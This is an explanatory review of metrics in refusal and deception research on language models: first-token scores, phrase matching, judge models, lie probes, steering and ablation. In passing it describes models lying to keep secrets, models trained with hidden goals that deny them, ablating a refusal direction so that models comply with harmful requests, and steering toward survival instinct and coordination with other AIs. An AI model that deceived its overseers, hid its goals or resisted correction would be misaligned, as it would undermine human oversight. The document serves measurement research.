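# How the choice of measured quantity changes conclusions in refusal and deception research

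## Four ways to measure refusal and deception

Large language models, the programs behind chat assistants, write replies one small piece of text at a time. Developers train them to answer most requests and refuse some, such as requests for help with a burglary. A model can also state something that conflicts with what it otherwise treats as true, which researchers study as lying and deception. Much safety research tries to change or detect these behaviours.

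Experiments on refusal and deception commonly use four measures: the scores a model gives to possible next words before it writes anything, the wording of the text it then writes, a second model's rating of that text, and the output of a small classifier applied to the first model's internal state. These measures are taken at different points in the computation, so an intervention can appear to succeed on one and fail on another. The question here is when and why they lead to different conclusions about whether an intervention worked.

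### From a request to a label

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) asked the chat model Gemma 7B to list three benefits of yoga for physical health, a harmless request. The software splits a request into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. Each of the model's layers then adds to these lists, and the running totals are the model's activations. Each list is also a point in a space with many dimensions, so researchers talk about "directions" in the activations.

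A probe is a small classifier that learns from labelled examples to detect some property, such as lying, from a model's internal activations. The most studied kind is the linear probe, which Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, describe as a logistic regression on the activations at one layer and one token. It multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. If the lies in the training set are longer than the honest answers, a probe can learn to detect length instead of lying. Hollinsworth and colleagues controlled their data for length and message count to prevent that.

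After the last layer, the model compares the final activation with a stored vector for every token in its vocabulary and gets one raw score per token, called the logit. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities: p(v) = exp(z(v)) / Σ exp(z(u)), where z(v) is the logit of token v and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Aboulalaâ (2026) points out in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* that adding the same constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. The probabilities therefore depend only on the differences between logits. If "I" has a logit two units above "Sure", "I" is about 7.4 times as probable.

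Next-token measures are taken before the model has written a word. One is the refusal-token score, the log-odds that the reply's first token will be one that typically opens a refusal. Gemma's refusals tend to begin "I cannot", so Arditi and colleagues could estimate its chance of refusing from the probability of "I" alone. They used the score as a low-compute proxy to filter prompts and choose between candidate interventions, but judged the final results on generated text. Another next-token measure, forced choice, compares the scores of fixed answers such as A and B.

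Aboulalaâ stresses that the model's output is the whole set of probabilities for the next token, and that choosing a token from it is a separate decision. Sampling picks a token at random, with each token's chance of being picked equal to its probability. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token. Either way, the chosen token is added to the input and the model runs again, until the reply, called the completion, is finished.

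Greedy decoding gives one repeatable answer per prompt, and Arditi and colleagues used it throughout. But that answer may be rare under sampling. If the most likely token has probability 0.9 at each of 50 steps, sampling will reproduce the greedy text only about once in 200 tries. The more important risk for safety is that greedy decoding can miss rare replies. If 2% of sampled replies contain something the model should withhold, the greedy reply may never show it, but 64 independent samples will include at least one such reply about 73% of the time. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models* (2024) compared greedy replies with 1,024 sampled replies to a query and found more toxicity in the samples for every model tested. In *Leak@k*, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025) describe how a single token can matter, because sampling the first token of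 a withheld fact makes the remaining tokens of that fact highly probable.

The last step is to label the completion. The simplest method is to search it for refusal phrases. Arditi and colleagues listed twelve, including "I'm sorry", "As an AI" and "I cannot", and counted a completion as a refusal if it contained any of them. Another method is to have a judge model classify the text. They also used this method, with Llama Guard 2, which Meta trained to detect harmful content and which labels a reply safe or unsafe. The attack success rate is the share of completions, over many harmful requests, that a given rule or judge counts as non-refusing or harmful.

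### What counts as a refusal

In ordinary use, a refusal is a reply that declines to do what the user asked. Some model replies open with a refusal but then give the answer, and others sound willing but deliver nothing. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) therefore classify replies by what they deliver, regardless of what they say they will do. Full compliance provides the requested output, partial compliance provides a recognisable part of it, and non-compliance does not provide it. They also separate explicit refusals, which directly negate the requested action and which phrase matching is designed to detect, from implicit ones, which the reader has to infer.

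Harmful compliance is a reply that supplies the harmful thing requested. It is not simply the opposite of refusal, because a reply can fail to refuse and still be useless. Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *INSEP*, point out that a harm classifier scores evasive, off-topic and garbled replies as safe, so a broken model can get the same score as one that refuses properly. They therefore measure coherence and directness alongside harm. They also measure over-refusal, the tendency to turn down harmless requests.

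Judges classify vague replies differently, partly because researchers give them different instructions. The judge prompt in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) scores a deflection or non-answer at zero on a scale of answering, the same as an outright refusal. The prompt in *ALTSTEER* (2026) counts any direct attempt at an answer as full compliance, however inaccurate or irrelevant. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) has an intermediate category for replies that appear cooperative but are deliberately vague or incomplete. The same vague reply could therefore be scored like a refusal, as full compliance, or as something in between. Human labellers also disagree. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), three authors labelled replies to 450 test prompts and disagreed on roughly 11%.

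### Why deception is harder to label

A reader can usually tell from a reply whether it delivers what the user wanted, but not whether it is a lie, because that depends on what the model believes. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, distinguish lying from inaccuracy, which can look the same in a reply. A model is inaccurate when its belief is false. It lies when its statement differs from its belief and it intends the receiver to accept the statement as true. A model that learned the wrong height for a mountain and repeats it is inaccurate but honest, while one that learned the right height and gives a different one to please a client is lying. Hollinsworth and colleagues define a "knowing falsehood" as a statement the model believes to be false, so a knowing falsehood can be true by accident.

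Ren and colleagues use "belief" to mean the answer a model gives without pressure to lie, provided that its answers to related questions are consistent. They put each model under pressure to say something false, then asked about the same fact three times in neutral terms. If the answer was yes or no, they also asked two indirect questions. A judge model extracted the position taken in each reply, and a program compared the positions. When the neutral answers conflicted, they recorded "no belief" rather than a lie. They also recorded evasive replies separately.

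Hollinsworth and colleagues accept three kinds of evidence that a model believes something: its answers to neutral questions, clear evidence in the conversation, such as a tool result it has just received, and training that it could only have fitted well by absorbing the fact. They used the third kind to study two models trained to have different hidden goals. Both models denied having one of those goals, which was a lie from one and honest from the other. A phrase match or a judge that sees only the denial cannot distinguish the lie from the honest denial, but their probe could tell the two sets of activations apart almost perfectly.

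Deception involves a model's goals as well as its beliefs, so a known falsehood is not enough to show it. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) defines strategic deception as a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in someone else to accomplish some outcome. A model that gives wrong answers whenever a trigger phrase appears may be responding by reflex, and one that lies in the role of a secret agent may be writing fiction on request. A prompt can also change what a model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Google's Gemini in its instructions that it was Qwen, a rival model, it kept to that identity so firmly that they thought its belief had changed. If so, "I am Qwen" was an honest answer. Telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen did not have the same effect.

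Hollinsworth and colleagues target statements a model knows to be false, so they don't need to establish intent. Smith and colleagues grant that falsehoods are easier to elicit than strategic deception, but they argue that it is still hard to tell what a model believes and whether it is role-playing. That seems right, and it means that when a probe and a label disagree about whether a model lied, the label may be wrong.

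### What the interventions change

Steering changes a model's activations while it runs. A researcher picks a concept, finds a direction associated with it, and adds that direction to the activations. Researchers often find the direction by subtracting the average activation on one set of prompts from the average on a contrasting set. *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) contrasts steering with fine-tuning, which changes the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), and with prompting, which changes its input. Steering changes neither, so switching it off restores the original model. Without steering, Gemma answered the yoga request by listing the benefits. When Arditi and colleagues added a direction associated with refusal, the reply began "I am unable to provide information" and warned that yoga could be dangerous.

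Directional ablation removes the part of an activation that lies along a chosen direction. If r is a unit vector in that direction and x is an activation, the operation replaces x with x − r(r·x), leaving everything at right angles to r unchanged. Arditi and colleagues applied this at every layer and token to test whether refusal depends on one direction. Ablation does not push the model towards any other behaviour, so researchers have to check what it writes in place of a refusal.

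Unlearning changes a model's weights through further training, aiming to remove particular knowledge and keep the rest. The ideal is a retrained reference, a model trained from the start without the data in question. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) gives a strict definition in which the unlearned weights must follow the same distribution as the retrained ones over the randomness of training, and matching answers on a finite list of prompts is not enough. The paper distinguishes removal from suppression, which blocks an output but may leave the information recoverable, and notes that a refusal alone does not establish removal. A wrong answer does not establish removal either. According to *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025), a wrong multiple-choice answer after unlearning could mean that the knowledge is gone, that the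 options have only changed order in the model's ranking, or that the model can no longer produce coherent text.

### One reply, four readings

In an invented example, a bakery's chat assistant has instructions that contain the recipe for the house loaf and forbid sharing it. When asked for the recipe, it always answers, "I cannot share that." A researcher ablates a direction associated with refusal and asks again. The assistant now answers, "I find that good bread comes down to care. Choose decent ingredients, take your time and let the oven do the rest. There is nothing more to our recipe than that."

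"Harm" here just means giving the recipe away, and the numbers are as invented as the bakery.

| Measure | What it reads | Result | Did the ablation stop the refusal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal-token score | Probability that the reply opens with "I" | Falls from 0.98 to 0.90; log-odds from 3.9 to 2.2 | No, the score still favours refusal |
| Refusal-phrase match | The completion | No listed phrase | Yes |
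| Harmfulness judge | The request and the completion | Safe, no recipe in the reply | Apparently not, since nothing got out |
| Lie probe | Activations during the last sentence | 0.85 for lying | No verdict, but it flags a falsehood |

Each of the four measures works as intended. The first-token score misses the change because the reply still begins with "I", although the next word is now "find" instead of "cannot". The phrase match correctly detects that the stock wording is gone. The judge correctly classifies the recipe as still secret, although a customer would hardly call the reply a proper refusal, and a judge with the *ALTSTEER* instructions might well classify it as full compliance. The probe detects something the other three were never meant to measure. The recipe is in the assistant's instructions, so the claim that there is nothing more to it counts as a knowing falsehood under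 the first of Hollinsworth and colleagues' tests.

Small changes in wording would alter the results in the table. If the ablated model favoured "Honestly, good bread comes down to care" as its opening, the refusal-token score would switch to non-refusal. If the last sentence began "I'm sorry to disappoint you, but", the phrase match would switch to refusal. In both cases, the customer would learn exactly as much as before.

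## Scores read from the next token

In the bakery example, the refusal-token score stayed positive because the reply still began with "I". Every score computed from the next token has this limit, because it covers only one position in a reply that may be hundreds of tokens long. Researchers still use these scores, mostly to sort prompts and compare interventions before generating any text.

### From logit difference to forced choice

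The simplest of these scores is the logit difference, the logit of one answer token minus the logit of the opposing one. Suppose a model has to answer A or B. Dividing one softmax probability by the other cancels the sum over the vocabulary:

p(A) / p(B) = exp(z(A) − z(B))

The logit difference is therefore the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities. A forced-choice test ignores all other tokens and rescales these two probabilities so that they add up to 1:

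P(A, given A or B) = p(A) / (p(A) + p(B)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(z(A) − z(B))))

The last expression is the sigmoid function applied to the logit difference. Equal logits give 0.5 and a difference of 2 gives 0.88. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023), a model choosing between two names had an average logit difference of about 3.5 in favour of the right one. A difference of that size makes the right name about 33 times as probable as the wrong one, which is a probability of 0.97 if only the two names are considered.

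Rescaling the probabilities of A and B to sum to 1 discards their original total. If A has a probability of 0.02, B has 0.01 and "Sure" has 0.90, the forced choice gives A a probability of 0.67. When writing freely, the model would usually begin with "Sure" and might then pick B.

### First tokens against written answers

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, measured how often the two methods disagree. They gave multiple-choice questions to six chat models and recorded the option with the highest first-token probability. They also let each model write a greedy reply, from which a trained classifier extracted the chosen option. These are the results on MMLU, a general-knowledge exam, when the prompt asked for a single letter:

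| Model | Answers that differ | Accuracy from text | Accuracy from first token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 51.4% | 41.0% | 34.9% |
| Llama 2 13B | 35.3% | 47.6% | 40.2% |
| Llama 2 70B | 13.2% | 55.6% | 53.9% |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 15.1% | 52.0% | 51.2% |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 10.2% | 53.6% | 53.2% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 9.0% | 66.3% | 65.9% |

Average accuracy hides most of the disagreement between the two methods. For Llama 2 7B, their accuracies are only six points apart, but their answers differ on more than half the questions. Sometimes both answers are wrong, and some questions that only one method gets right are offset by questions that only the other gets right.

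Refusals explain part of the mismatch between first-token and written answers. On 414 opinion-survey questions, the mismatch for Llama 2 7B reached 66.2%, and the model refused up to 51.4% of the questions. But a considerable share of the mismatch had nothing to do with refusal. One cause was a sample answer in the prompt. When the prompt included "Answer: C", the first-token method picked C about 85% of the time for Llama 2 70B, while the written answers were spread more evenly. Llama 2 7B also refused every MMLU question on moral scenarios, yet the first-token method still extracted a letter from each one. This is the more serious problem for refusal research, because a method that compares only A, B, C and D cannot record that the model declined to answer.

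The first token of a model's response sometimes doesn't contain its answer. In *Look at the Text*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024) found that Llama 2 always began with a space token and Gemma 7B usually wrote "Answer:" before the letter, so they also tried the second token for Llama and the third for Gemma. This made the scores slightly more stable when they reworded questions or reordered options, but still less stable than the written answers. The rate of mismatch between first-token and written answers ranged from 10.2% to 56.8% across the four models. Gemma had the highest rate, and its accuracy was 30.2% by first token and 50.8% by text.

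These percentages describe chat models from 2023 and early 2024 and are not reliable estimates for current models. Within the Llama 2 family, the mismatch fell steeply with size, probably because larger models follow formatting instructions better. In models that reason before they answer, the first token begins the reasoning, so it may be a poor predictor of the reply. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha, 2026) used first-token scores on Qwen 3 8B with the model's thinking mode off.

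### The refusal-token score

The refusal-token score compares two groups of tokens instead of two single tokens. Arditi and colleagues define a set R of tokens that typically open a model's refusals and add up their probabilities:

P(refusal) = Σ p(t), for t in R

score = log( P(refusal) / (1 − P(refusal)) )

The softmax denominator cancels here too, leaving the log of the summed exp(z) over R minus the same quantity over the rest of the vocabulary. The score is therefore a logit difference between two pools of tokens. A score of zero means the listed openings together are as likely as all other openings together.

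To find which openings distinguish refusals, Arditi and colleagues compared Gemma 2B's average next-token probabilities on 128 harmful prompts with those on 128 harmless ones. They used very few refusal tokens per model family. The Qwen chat models have two, the first tokens of "I'm sorry" and "As an AI". The Gemma, Yi, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families have one each, which for Llama 3 is "I", from "I cannot".

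But "I" also begins many replies that aren't refusals. "I'd be glad to help" would count fully towards refusal. Arditi and colleagues give a similar example. After removing the refusal direction from Llama 3 70B, they asked it for proof that the Earth is flat. The reply began "I'm happy to help!" and then explained that the Earth is round. It starts with the token used to score refusal in Llama 3, yet it contains none of their refusal phrases.

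The set can also miss refusals. Llama 3's set contains neither "Unfortunately" nor "Sorry", so a refusal that starts with either word counts as a non-refusal. Even when the score classifies the opening correctly, the rest of the reply may not match it. After the same edit, Qwen 72B began one answer with "As an AI language model, I cannot" and then gave a general outline of what it had just declined to provide.

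### What a change of two units does

Log-odds keep differences visible when a probability is close to 0 or 1, but equal changes in the score can have very different effects on what a user sees. Lowering the score by 2 always divides the odds of a refusal opening by about 7.4. If an intervention lowers the score from 5 to 3, the probability of a refusal opening falls from 0.993 to 0.953, and the greedy reply still begins as a refusal. If it lowers the score from 1 to −1, the probability falls from 0.731 to 0.269, and the greedy reply no longer begins as a refusal.

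Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) also warn in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that increasing a single logit by 2 can raise the token's probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability.

The switch at zero rests on the assumption that a reply has only two possible openings, one that refuses and one that complies. A real vocabulary has many thousands of tokens, and greedy decoding picks the most probable single token, whichever group it belongs to. If the score is −1 and "I" is the only refusal token, "I" has a probability of 0.269. The other tokens share the remaining 0.731, but if none of them has more than 0.2, the greedy reply still begins with "I". With two refusal tokens, the error can go the other way. If the refusal tokens "I" and "As" have 0.30 and 0.25, and "Sure" has 0.45, the score is slightly positive but the greedy reply begins with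 "Sure".

Under sampling, the share of each opening changes gradually with the score rather than switching at a threshold. The fall in the score from 5 to 3 raises the share of other openings about sevenfold, from 0.7% to 4.7%, but greedy replies would not show this increase.

### Filtering prompts and choosing directions

Arditi and colleagues used the score at two points before they judged any completions. They first filtered their validation and test prompts, dropping harmful prompts that scored below zero and harmless ones that scored above it. This leaves clear cases, but it also drops any harmful prompt that the model refuses in words outside the token set, so the score already works on the prompts that remain.

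"Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction" used the log-odds that the next token opens a refusal as a score for choosing the refusal direction. Each candidate was the difference between average activations on harmful and harmless prompts, taken at one layer and one token position near the end of the prompt. The paper computed each candidate's average score on 32 harmful validation prompts with the direction ablated, and on harmless prompts with the direction added. It selected the candidate with the lowest score under ablation, among those that pushed the harmless average above zero when added and left next-token probabilities on harmless prompts almost unchanged when ablated. For Llama 3 8B, the selected direction scored −9.7 when ablated and 7.7 when added. For Llama 3 70B, the score when added was only 0.13, which corresponds to a refusal opening about 53% of the time.

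Arditi and colleagues also excluded directions from the last fifth of the layers, because a direction so close to the output may do little more than raise or lower the probability of the token "I". Ablating such a direction would produce an excellent score by blocking the usual first word of a refusal, without changing whatever makes the model refuse. Anyone who optimises an intervention against a first-token score faces the same risk.

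Averaging scores across prompts can also hide prompts where refusal remains likely. The winning direction for Qwen 72B had an average score of −4.2 under ablation. If every prompt had that score, refusal openings would fall to about 1.5%. But the average would also be −4.2 if half the prompts scored −10 and the other half 1.6, and then half the greedy replies could still open as refusals.

Arditi and colleagues went on to judge the chosen direction on completions, which was a sound check on that direction. But the check could not show whether selecting by score had ruled out a better candidate, such as a direction that changes the body of a reply but not its first word.

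A little evidence suggests that the score helps select effective directions. In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) followed nearly the same procedure on Llama 3.1 8B. Ablating the selected direction cut the refusal rate from 99% to 2%, while ablating two other candidates, picked at random, left it at 100% and 55%. Beating two random candidates is a weak test, but the result suggests that the first token carries information about the whole reply.

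Cheng and colleagues still used the score to choose their steering vectors in 2026, but they changed the procedure. For harmful prompts, they subtracted each candidate direction instead of ablating it. They then applied the sigmoid to the average scores on harmful and harmless prompts, and picked the candidate with the lowest difference (harmful minus harmless). Under the original rule, a candidate that lowers the score on harmful prompts to −14 easily beats one that lowers it to −5. The sigmoid converts these scores to probabilities of roughly 0.000001 and 0.007, which are so close that the effect on harmless prompts would decide between the candidates. The new rule could therefore select a different direction from the same scores.

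### The token set in other languages

A set of refusal tokens built for English fails when the model answers in another language. If a model refuses in German with "Ich kann", the English token "I" might have a probability of 0.001, which gives a score of −6.9. The refusal would then look like near-certain compliance, and the filtering step would throw out almost every harmful prompt.

Wang and colleagues therefore built a separate set for each model and language. They ran harmful and harmless prompts in the language and kept the most frequent first tokens that were distinctive of replies to the harmful ones. Some of the results:

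| Language | Qwen2.5 7B | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | I, As | I, It | I |
| German | Ich, Es | Ich | Ich |
| Chinese | 我 | 我, 很 | 我 |
| Korean | 죄 | 죄 | 저 |
| Yoruba | Mo | Mi, Emi | I |

Most entries are forms of "I", but they can differ between models for the same language. In Korean, Qwen and Gemma tend to open with the first syllable of an apology, and Llama with a polite "I". For Thai, the Llama set contains only the first letter of a word for "I", so a response that opens with any other word the tokenizer splits after that letter would also count as a refusal.

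The Yoruba entry for Llama is the English word "I", presumably because the model tends to refuse Yoruba requests in English. A judge model found that Llama 3.1 complied with 82.9% of harmful prompts in Yoruba, compared with 1.9% in English, so the Yoruba token set is derived from few refusals and is less reliable than the English one. Scores from the two languages are not comparable without a check against translated completions, which Wang and colleagues ran for their main results.

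### Why researchers keep using these scores

The most obvious reason to score directions from the next token is that it takes much less computation than generating full replies. Llama 3 8B has 32 layers and five token positions in its chat format, which gives 160 candidate directions. Testing each on 32 harmful and 32 harmless prompts takes 10,240 readings of the next token. Generating full replies, at Arditi and colleagues' limit of 512 tokens each, could take 5.2 million tokens, and each reply would then need a label. Using the next-token score, selection took about an hour even for their largest models, which have 72 billion parameters.

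The scores also have no sampling noise, because the model's probabilities for a given prompt are fixed. A rerun returns the same number, apart from small rounding differences. A refusal rate from one sampled reply to each of 100 prompts has a standard error of up to 5 percentage points, which can hide a modest effect. Greedy decoding also avoids random draws, but it gives only a yes or no for each prompt. Neither method removes uncertainty from the choice of prompts.

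The third advantage is that the score can detect changes that don't show in the text, like the fall from 5 to 3. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) make this argument in *Steering to Say No* for models that take images as well as text. They reported refusal rates for their main results and added the refusal-token score to detect subtle changes in the tendency to refuse. In one test, they used only the score. They gave a model images with no text and found lower scores when they left out a part of the training meant to make it attend to the image. The drop suggests that this part had some effect, but doesn't show whether any reply would have read differently. The score may also have favoured their method somewhat, because they derived the steering direction by appending a fixed refusal, such as "Sorry,", to the prompts, and "Sorry" is one of the tokens they count.

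### Choosing a metric inside the model

Sensitivity matters most in activation patching, a technique for finding which parts of a model contribute to an answer. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes it as three runs. In the first, the model processes a clean prompt, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", and the researcher stores its activations. In the second, it processes a corrupted version, "The Colosseum is in". In the third, it processes the corrupted version again while the researcher replaces one component's activation with the stored one. If the answer moves back towards "Paris", that component contributes to the answer.

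The measured change in the answer depends on the metric. Zhang and Nanda compared the probability of "Paris", the logit difference between "Paris" and "Rome", and the KL divergence, which measures how much the whole next-token distribution differs from the clean run's. Their main test used GPT-2 small and sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", which should continue with "Mary". Earlier work had identified the attention heads involved (components that carry information from one token to another), including two that make the right name less likely.

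When Zhang and Nanda corrupted the sentences by swapping names, logit difference and KL divergence each detected both of these negative heads, but probability detected only one, likely because it cannot fall below zero. If the corrupted run gives "Mary" a probability of 0.02, a component that suppresses "Mary" can lower it by at most 0.02, while the logit can keep falling. When they used random noise instead of name swaps, all three metrics detected both heads. Zhang and Nanda recommend the logit difference, although it found only one of the three heads that promote the right name.

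*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* favors the logit difference over a count of flipped answers. Suppose a patch cuts the average logit difference from 3.5 to 1.5. That removes more than half of the difference, but the right name is still 4.5 times as probable as the wrong one, so a typical answer does not flip. Heimersheim and Nanda also recommend continuous metrics, though they consider discrete ones suitable for confirming a finding. For refusal, it likewise makes sense to use a graded score to locate the parts of a model that contribute, and the written reply to decide whether the model refused.

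Cheng and colleagues extended the logit difference beyond the first token. They fed a model a finished reply one position at a time and recorded which token it would choose next with and without steering. Wherever the two choices differed, they compared the logits of those two tokens. For Gemma 2 2B, the choices differed at about a quarter of roughly 154,000 positions. Because the comparison ignores all other tokens, they repeated the analysis with a measure based on KL divergence, and the sub-networks it identified reproduced the effect of steering about equally well. In this setting, unlike Zhang and Nanda's, the choice of metric made little difference. The method covers the whole reply, but it needs a finished reply, so it loses much of the efficiency that makes first-token scores attractive.

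## Steering: forced-choice scores against free text

Researchers usually test steering with a forced choice, checking whether the probability of the intended answer goes up. The test is easy to run and repeatable, but people who use a steered model read the text it writes. Studies since 2024 have compared the two measures and found that forced-choice gains often don't appear in free text.

### Contrastive activation addition, step by step

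Most of these comparisons use contrastive activation addition (CAA), which Panickssery and colleagues developed on Llama 2 in 2023. *How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) describes one version in full.

The method starts with a set of questions that each have two opposed answers. For sycophancy, the tendency to go along with whatever the user thinks, one answer agrees with the user's opinion and the other keeps to a contrary judgement. The researcher runs the model on each question twice, once with each answer appended, and stores the activation at the answer's position after a chosen layer. Subtracting one activation from the other removes most of what the two versions share, such as the topic. The steering direction is the average difference over all N questions:

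v = (1/N) Σ (h⁺ − h⁻)

Here h⁺ is the activation with the answer that shows the behaviour, and h⁻ is the activation with the opposite answer. Raj used 204 to 900 questions per behaviour, then rescaled the directions so that within each layer they had the same length for all behaviours.

To steer the model, the software adds α times this direction to the activation at each token while the model writes its reply. A positive α pushes the model towards the behaviour and a negative α pushes it away, with the size of α setting the strength.

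The researcher tests the model on new forced-choice questions. The steering effect is the average change from the unsteered model in the probability of the answer that shows the behaviour.

The direction and the test therefore both use a format with two prepared answers. The direction comes from the position where the model has just received one of the answers, and the test measures the model just before it picks one. A direction that affected only how the model chooses from a list would score well on this test but might have no effect on an ordinary reply.

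### Two counterexamples from 2024

The first doubts about steering came from forced-choice scores. Tan, Chanin and colleagues varied α from −1.5 to 1.5 and measured the logit difference between the two answers, which should rise steadily if steering works. Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2024) report in *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Behavior Steering Interventions in LLMs* that Tan's group found reliability differed widely between behaviours. For some behaviours, reasonable changes to the prompt broke the effect, and only some directions worked well on unfamiliar kinds of input.

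Pres and colleagues then removed the answer options. They steered Llama 2 7B Chat towards corrigibility, meaning willingness to let people correct or change it, while a system prompt told it never to let users change it. They asked whether it authorised a change to a more formal tone. Given the options "Yes, I authorize this change" and "No, I don't authorize this change", the steered model chose yes. Without the options, but with the same steering, it replied that it could not change its tone "without proper authorization".

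Their second example shows the opposite. They told the model to be farsighted, steered it towards myopia (a preference for quick rewards) and offered it a new car now or a better one in a year. After the words "As a farsighted individual, I would prefer the", the model continued with "latter option" and chose to wait. Steering had made the short-term choice more likely, but a reader who saw only the answer would conclude that it had failed. "Latter" and "immediate" each had a probability of 0.39 as the next word. With "shorter" at 0.10 and "short" at 0.06, words for the short-term choice totalled about 0.55. None of the unsteered model's ten most probable words pointed to that choice.

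Each example is one prompt and one sampled reply, so the two show that a mismatch can happen but not how often. In the myopia example, the text looked unsteered because there was only one sample, so this case is weaker evidence against reading text than it first appears. The sampling method kept only the most probable words, up to a total probability of 0.9, which left four here. About 59% of reruns would have picked one of the three short-term words, and the chance of at least one such opening in five reruns is about 99%. More sampling might also have changed the corrigibility result, although there the written reply is the less favourable measure and nobody has published the probabilities behind it.

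### Prewritten answers as a substitute

Pres and colleagues proposed a test that keeps the precision of probabilities but drops the answer options. They took 50 open-ended prompts for each of three behaviours and had GPT-4 write two continuations for each prompt, one that shows the behaviour and one that opposes it. They measured the probability the Llama model assigned to each token of these continuations, with and without steering. They then rescaled the log-likelihoods and averaged the changes over the hardest cases, which were the matching continuations least likely under the unsteered model and the opposing ones most likely under it.

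These are the changes for the hardest quarter. ITI, or inference-time intervention, is an older method that steers selected attention heads towards truthful answers.

| Steering | Matching continuations | Opposing continuations |
|---|---|---|
| ITI, towards truthfulness | up 0.08 | down 0.08 |
| CAA, away from hallucination | up 0.03 | down 0.04 |
| CAA, towards hallucination | up 0.01 | down 0.02 |
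| CAA, towards corrigibility | down 0.01 | down 0.04 |
| CAA, towards myopia | down 0.02 | down 0.05 |

The separate columns are useful because they show that steering towards myopia made both the farsighted and the myopic continuations less likely. A score that compares the two would show a gain of 0.03 for myopia, because the farsighted text lost more probability. In an actual reply, the lost probability must go to other text, which may not be myopic.

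The model doesn't write anything in this test either, and the two continuations are in effect a forced choice with longer options. If steering made the model evasive, as in the corrigibility example, neither continuation would capture it. Pres and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4's wording may be unlike anything Llama 2 would produce. They consider this less critical because they compare likelihoods before and after steering. That comparison does remove a constant penalty for unfamiliar style, but the test still covers only two of the replies the model could give.

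### The same settings on open questions

Raj made the most direct comparison so far, by choosing steering settings on forced-choice data and then using them unchanged for written answers. The experiment covered four chat models (Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B) and seven behaviours: sycophancy, refusal, hallucination, corrigibility, survival instinct, preference for short-term reward and coordination with other AI systems.

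For each model and behaviour, Raj chose the layer where steering moved the forced-choice answers most in both directions. From nine values of the steering strength α between −2 and 2, Raj chose the one that gave the largest gain without lowering the score on any of three multiple-choice tests of knowledge and common sense by more than a set limit. Raj used limits of 1, 3 and 5 percentage points, and checked them against the pessimistic end of the confidence interval. The layer and strengths then stayed fixed, regardless of later test results.

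This produced 109 different settings that included some steering. On questions held out from the selection, they raised the average probability of the intended answer by 0.124, compared with 0.125 during selection. If both answers start out equally likely, that raises the probability from 0.50 to about 0.62, or the logit difference by half a unit. The gain varied by model, from 0.081 for Qwen2.5 to 0.168 for Llama 2. Random directions of the same length had almost no effect, and neither did directions built from the same examples with shuffled labels or random directions adjusted to disturb unrelated prompts equally. By the usual standard, CAA worked, and the effect came from the particular directions.

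Raj then took three of the behaviours at the 3-point budget and wrote 24 open questions for each. Every model answered each question with negative, no and positive steering, using greedy decoding, which gave 288 sets of three answers. GPT-5.6 Sol scored every answer from 0 to 4 for the behaviour. It was not told which model had written the answer or how Raj had steered that model.

| Behaviour | Negative steering | No steering | Positive steering |
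|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
| Hallucination | about 2.08 | 1.86 | about 2.08 |

Only the sycophancy score changes in the expected order, from lowest when the model is steered away from the trait to highest when it is steered towards it. Steering away from refusal lowers the refusal score, but steering towards it doesn't raise the score. The drop of 0.11 is small for about 90 answers per condition and may be noise. The unsteered average of 2.62 leaves room for the score to rise, although a question that the model already refuses outright can't score any higher. Hallucination is the clearest failure, because its score rises whichever way the model is steered.

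The average forced-choice gain of 0.124 isn't directly comparable with these three rows because it covers all seven behaviours and all three budgets. But forced-choice scores supported an effect in 48 of the 56 combinations at the 3-point budget, and therefore in at least 16 of the 24 behind this table. There is a closer comparison for hallucination, where Raj applied the same settings to 150 two-choice questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around popular misconceptions. The answers moved as intended in seven of eight cases, by 0.035 to 0.092, so the directions did carry over to unfamiliar questions when the true answer was one of the options.

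That suggests one explanation for the hallucination row. A forced choice only requires the model to rank the true answer above the false one, whereas free text requires it to produce the true answer, which any push away from its normal activations may make harder. Other results from the same settings fit this explanation. Accuracy on written answers to maths problems fell by an average of 10 points, even though Raj had limited losses on the three multiple-choice tests to 3. Maths may be easier to disrupt than general knowledge, and only 14 of the 56 combinations showed a clear loss on the 64 problems. Still, the gap between the multiple-choice and written results looks much like the one between forced-choice and written hallucination.

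When written answers hit the length limit, Raj reran them with a limit of 4,096 tokens, but 12 of the 288 sets still contained an unfinished answer. All 12 came from Llama 3.1, seven under negative refusal steering and five under positive hallucination steering. Raj dropped these sets before judging, which left 276 sets, or 828 answers. The table therefore omits the cases in which steering did the most visible damage, which a forced choice could not have revealed. The exclusions are unlikely to explain the odd hallucination row, however. The rise under negative steering would disappear only if the judge had given essentially all five missing questions a 4 without steering and a 0 with it.

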